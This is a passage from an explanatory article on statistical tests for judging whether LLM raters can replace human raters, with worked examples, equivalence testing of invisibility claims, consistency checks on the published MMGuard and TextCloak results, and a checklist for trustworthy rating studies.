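4. A statistical test determines whether the model's share is larger than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance exists because a model is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
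5. The researcher repeats this for each person and corrects for having run several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe rate 100 questions, and the researcher sets Ana's scores aside. The model matches Ben and Chloe better than Ana does on 20 questions, worse on 15 and equally well on 65. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 85% and Ana's is 80%, and the model easily wins the comparison. If the model had done better on 12 questions and worse on 30, the shares would be 70% and 88%. The gap of 18 points is within the allowance of 20, but the model would lose because 100 questions are too few to show that the true gap is also below 20.

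Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 or earlier on ten collections of human ratings. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Results varied with the quality being rated. For photographs of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A model that passes on a text's fluency may therefore fail on its answerability, so each quality needs its own test.

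Both studies of protected data had three people rate items, 60 in one study and 120 in the other, which is enough for this check. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, most models that could pass with an allowance of 0.2 needed fewer than 100 items to do so. Ten or twenty items from each dataset would be too few to test radiographs or medical questions separately.

Scores that bunch at the top are a problem for this test too. Suppose three people rate 60 questions, and each gives a 2 to three questions that the other two rate 3. All other ratings are 3s. A program that gives every question a 3 without reading it matches the other two people at least as well as the person left out does on all 60 questions. That person does at least as well as the program on only 57, so the program passes against all three people.

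Something similar happened with a real model on a collection of ratings of machine-written summaries, where people gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-7B, a small model, passed because it also gave the top score almost every time, although its scores across the collection's four qualities had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. The larger models gave the top score about 30% of the time and failed. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare scores more weight in such cases. Putting four scored examples in the prompt also moved the models' scores closer to people's.

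The test also assumes that the majority is right. If one radiologist out of three notices that a protected X-ray hides a fracture line, a model that agrees with the other two can pass. When a single person's judgement matters most, such as an artist's view of their own cloaked painting, Calderon and colleagues suggest recruiting a few less expert people and testing whether the model's ratings or theirs are closer to the expert's.

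Few large studies have the same people rate every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a version that needs only three human ratings per item, and the raters can differ from item to item. A program draws a random set of items and computes alpha for the three human ratings, then replaces one rating per item with the model's and computes alpha again. It repeats this hundreds of times. Alpha may fall by up to 10% of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus the human alpha. For example, if the human alpha is 0.60, the disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall to 0.56 when the model's ratings are included. The model passes if the drop stays within this limit in about 95% of the draws.

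The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset when the prompt told them to reason step by step, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose preview version was one of MMGuard's judges, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets, more than any other model. None of those datasets concerned protected images or text, so the result is encouraging for that judge but doesn't show how well it notices faint noise.

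Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when the human raters' alpha is at least 0.2. In their simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once that alpha fell below 0.1. The two raters with an alpha of −0.04 are far below the minimum, so the test could not justify replacing either of them. Ratings of image noise could easily fall below it too, since alpha was under 0.2 in most of the datasets in which people chose the generated picture, video or speech clip they preferred.

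### Correcting many model ratings with a few human ones

A model that is too lenient to replace people can still save them work, if people rate a random part of the items and the researcher corrects the model's average accordingly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the method, which makes no assumptions about how the model arrives at its predictions. For an owner with 1,100 protected questions, the steps could look like this:

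1. The model rates all 1,100 questions for naturalness from 1 to 3.
2. People rate 100 of them, drawn at random, without seeing the model's scores.
3. The researcher averages the model's scores on the other 1,000 questions, which gives 2.80.
4. On the 100 shared questions, people average 2.55 and the model 2.78, so the model is 0.23 too generous.
5. The corrected estimate is 2.80 − 0.23 = 2.57.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the general formula:

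estimate = (1/N) · Σ f(x̃ᵢ) + (1/n) · Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

Here f is the model's score, y is a person's score, N is the number of items that only the model rated, and n is the number that both people and the model rated. A plain average of 2.55 from people and 2.80 from the model would be about 2.68. The corrected estimate treats people's scores as the standard and uses the model only to make the estimate more precise.

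The gain depends on how closely the model's ratings track people's from item to item. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.6 for people's ratings, 0.5 for the model's ratings, and 0.4 for the difference between the two. The average of the 100 human ratings alone has a margin of error of ±0.12. Adding the model's ratings reduces it to ±0.08, about the same as with 195 human ratings.

If the model's scores had little to do with people's, the difference between them could have a standard deviation of 0.7. The margin would then be ±0.14, worse than with no model at all. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the model a weight, λ, that depends on how useful its predictions turn out to be. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the weighted formula is

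estimate = (λ/N) · Σ f(x̃ᵢ) + (1/n) · Σ (yᵢ − λ f(xᵢ))

Setting λ = 0 uses only the human ratings, and λ = 1 gives the original method. In the example, λ = 0.5 gives 1.40 + (2.55 − 1.39) = 2.56. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the model is biased.

The method requires people to rate a random sample, because a correction from easy questions doesn't apply to difficult ones. It corrects the model's average, so it doesn't identify which questions the model misjudged. It also can't correct errors in the human scores. If the raters belong to the team that built the protection tool and judge it leniently, the correction pulls the model's average towards their lenient scores.

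### Why "no significant difference" is not invisibility

Suppose viewers compare 60 pairs of images, try to pick the protected one in each pair, and choose correctly 30 times, as often as guessing would predict. The researchers find no statistically significant difference from 50% and conclude that nobody can see the change.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because 60 trials leave a wide margin of error:

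1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) = 0.127

The true rate could be anywhere from about 37% to 63%, so viewers may well have seen the change in one image out of five, which corresponds to 60% correct answers. Viewers with a true rate of 60% would get the 39 out of 60 correct answers needed for significance at the usual 5% level only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the researchers would report no significant difference, even though viewers saw the change in one image out of five. Google's invisibility rule for SynthID has the same weakness when there are few ratings.

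An equivalence test requires researchers to show that viewers can't reliably detect the alterations, rather than assume it. The researchers first decide on the highest rate of correct answers they would accept, say 60%. They then calculate how likely viewers would be to get as few answers right as they did, or fewer, if the true rate were 60%. If that probability is below 5%, the researchers can conclude that the true rate is lower than 60%.

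With 30 correct answers out of 60, the probability is about 7.5%, so the protection fails the test. It would pass with 29 or fewer, but even if the change were invisible, viewers would score that low only about 45% of the time. The table shows how many trials give an invisible change an 80% chance of passing.

| Highest rate accepted | Share of images in which viewers could still see the change | Trials needed |
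|---|---|---|
| 65% | 30% | about 65 |
| 60% | 20% | about 150 |
| 55% | 10% | about 610 |
| 52.5% | 5% | about 2,470 |

A full equivalence test also sets a lower limit, such as 40%, because viewers who choose wrongly much more often than chance can tell the two images apart but mistake which one is protected. Testing against limits of 40% and 60% takes about 210 trials.

These numbers are valid only if every trial is independent. If six viewers each judge ten pairs, one sharp-eyed viewer contributes ten good answers, so the 60 trials provide less information than judgments from 60 different people. The average can also hide such viewers. If three viewers out of 30 always spot the change and the rest guess, the overall rate is only 55%. Researchers should therefore publish the results for each viewer.

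Zhao and colleagues describe TextCloak's ratings as comparable to those of clean text. The average stealthiness scores are 2.82 for TextCloak and 2.92 for clean text, but the paper does not state how large a loss would be acceptable. If the difference between the two versions of a text has a standard deviation of 0.3 points across 120 texts, the true loss could plausibly be as large as 0.145. TextCloak would then meet a limit of 0.2 but not one of 0.1. Researchers need to set the limit before they see the data, because afterwards it is easy to choose one that the method meets.

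### Checking the two studies

Neither the MMGuard study nor the TextCloak study includes a measure of agreement. Because both pool human scores with model scores, readers can't run any of the tests above, but they can still check whether the published numbers are consistent with each other.

Zhao and colleagues report about 180 judge queries for MMGuard, enough for one query per judge for each pair. But rating all six versions of every pair separately would have taken 1,080 queries.

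The raters may have seen only some of the pairs in each version, but the published averages make an even split unlikely. If all six raters scored the same 12 pairs for each altered version, each average would come from 72 whole-number scores. A total of 181 gives 2.51 and 182 gives 2.53, so the published 2.52 for image naturalness could not occur. If they scored ten pairs for each of the six versions, each average would come from 60 scores, and the published 2.14 for coherence could not occur. Nick Brown and James Heathers, who used this kind of check on published psychology results, call it the GRIM test. The raters may have scored more pairs than the models did, which would remove the problem.

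The judges may also have received all versions of a pair in one query. This would explain the 180 queries and help explain why three versions have identical averages for coherence and answerability, and why image naturalness is 2.52 in all four versions with image noise. If the judges had scored the versions separately, 360 times each, the averages of even two equally good versions would match to two decimals only about one time in nine. Judges who see equally grainy pictures side by side could easily give them the same score. However, the published description of the prompt mentions only one image and one text.

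Alternatively, the researchers may have rated the noise once and entered that score for every version made with the same budget. That would be reasonable for image naturalness but harder to defend for answerability, because the versions contain different trigger words.

The clean scores are also puzzling, because Zhao and colleagues state that the raters and judges saw only protected samples. They may have used "protected samples" loosely for the whole set, including clean versions. For naturalness, they may instead have given clean images the top score of 3.00 by definition, much as an unchanged image has infinite PSNR, since versions with an untouched image also have exactly 3.00.

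In the TextCloak study, each average has a ± figure that the researchers don't define. It can't be the standard deviation of the individual ratings, because clean text has a human utility of 2.99 ± 0.01, and whole-number scores that average 2.99 have a standard deviation of at least 0.10. The figure may instead describe how much the averages varied between the six raters or the six datasets.

The difference would matter to an owner considering MEM-5, the older method that inserts five tokens, whose stealthiness is 1.35 ± 0.56. If the 0.56 describes variation between raters, one of them could have given MEM-5 an average of 2.5 while the other five averaged 1.12. That rater, perhaps a model, would have barely noticed the inserted tokens. If the 0.56 describes variation between datasets, the tokens were more obvious in some kinds of text than in others.

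The ±1.19 on Textual UE's human utility is larger than a standard deviation can be at that average, so it may be a printing error. But software that extracts text from a PDF can also garble digits in tables, so it's best to check the PDF before counting the figure against the study.

All these gaps have innocent explanations, so none proves that a rating is wrong. Publishing the individual scores would close most of them. For MMGuard, that would be at most 8,640 numbers (60 pairs, six versions, six raters and four qualities), which would fit in an ordinary spreadsheet.

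### A checklist for a trustworthy study

Readers have good reason to trust the ratings in a study if the researchers:

- state how many items, versions and raters there were, in numbers that multiply to the total number of ratings;
- mix in clean and crudely altered items without telling the raters which they are;
- publish people's and models' scores in separate columns, with the share of ratings at each level;
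- report alpha for each quality, plus the agreement on low scores if most scores are 3s;
- test each LLM judge against people on the same quality and the same kind of material, or correct its average with a random sample of human ratings;
- choose the largest acceptable loss before collecting data, and run an equivalence test with enough trials to pass it;
- show results for each kind of material and each viewer, along with the worst items;
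- define every ± figure;
- release the individual scores.
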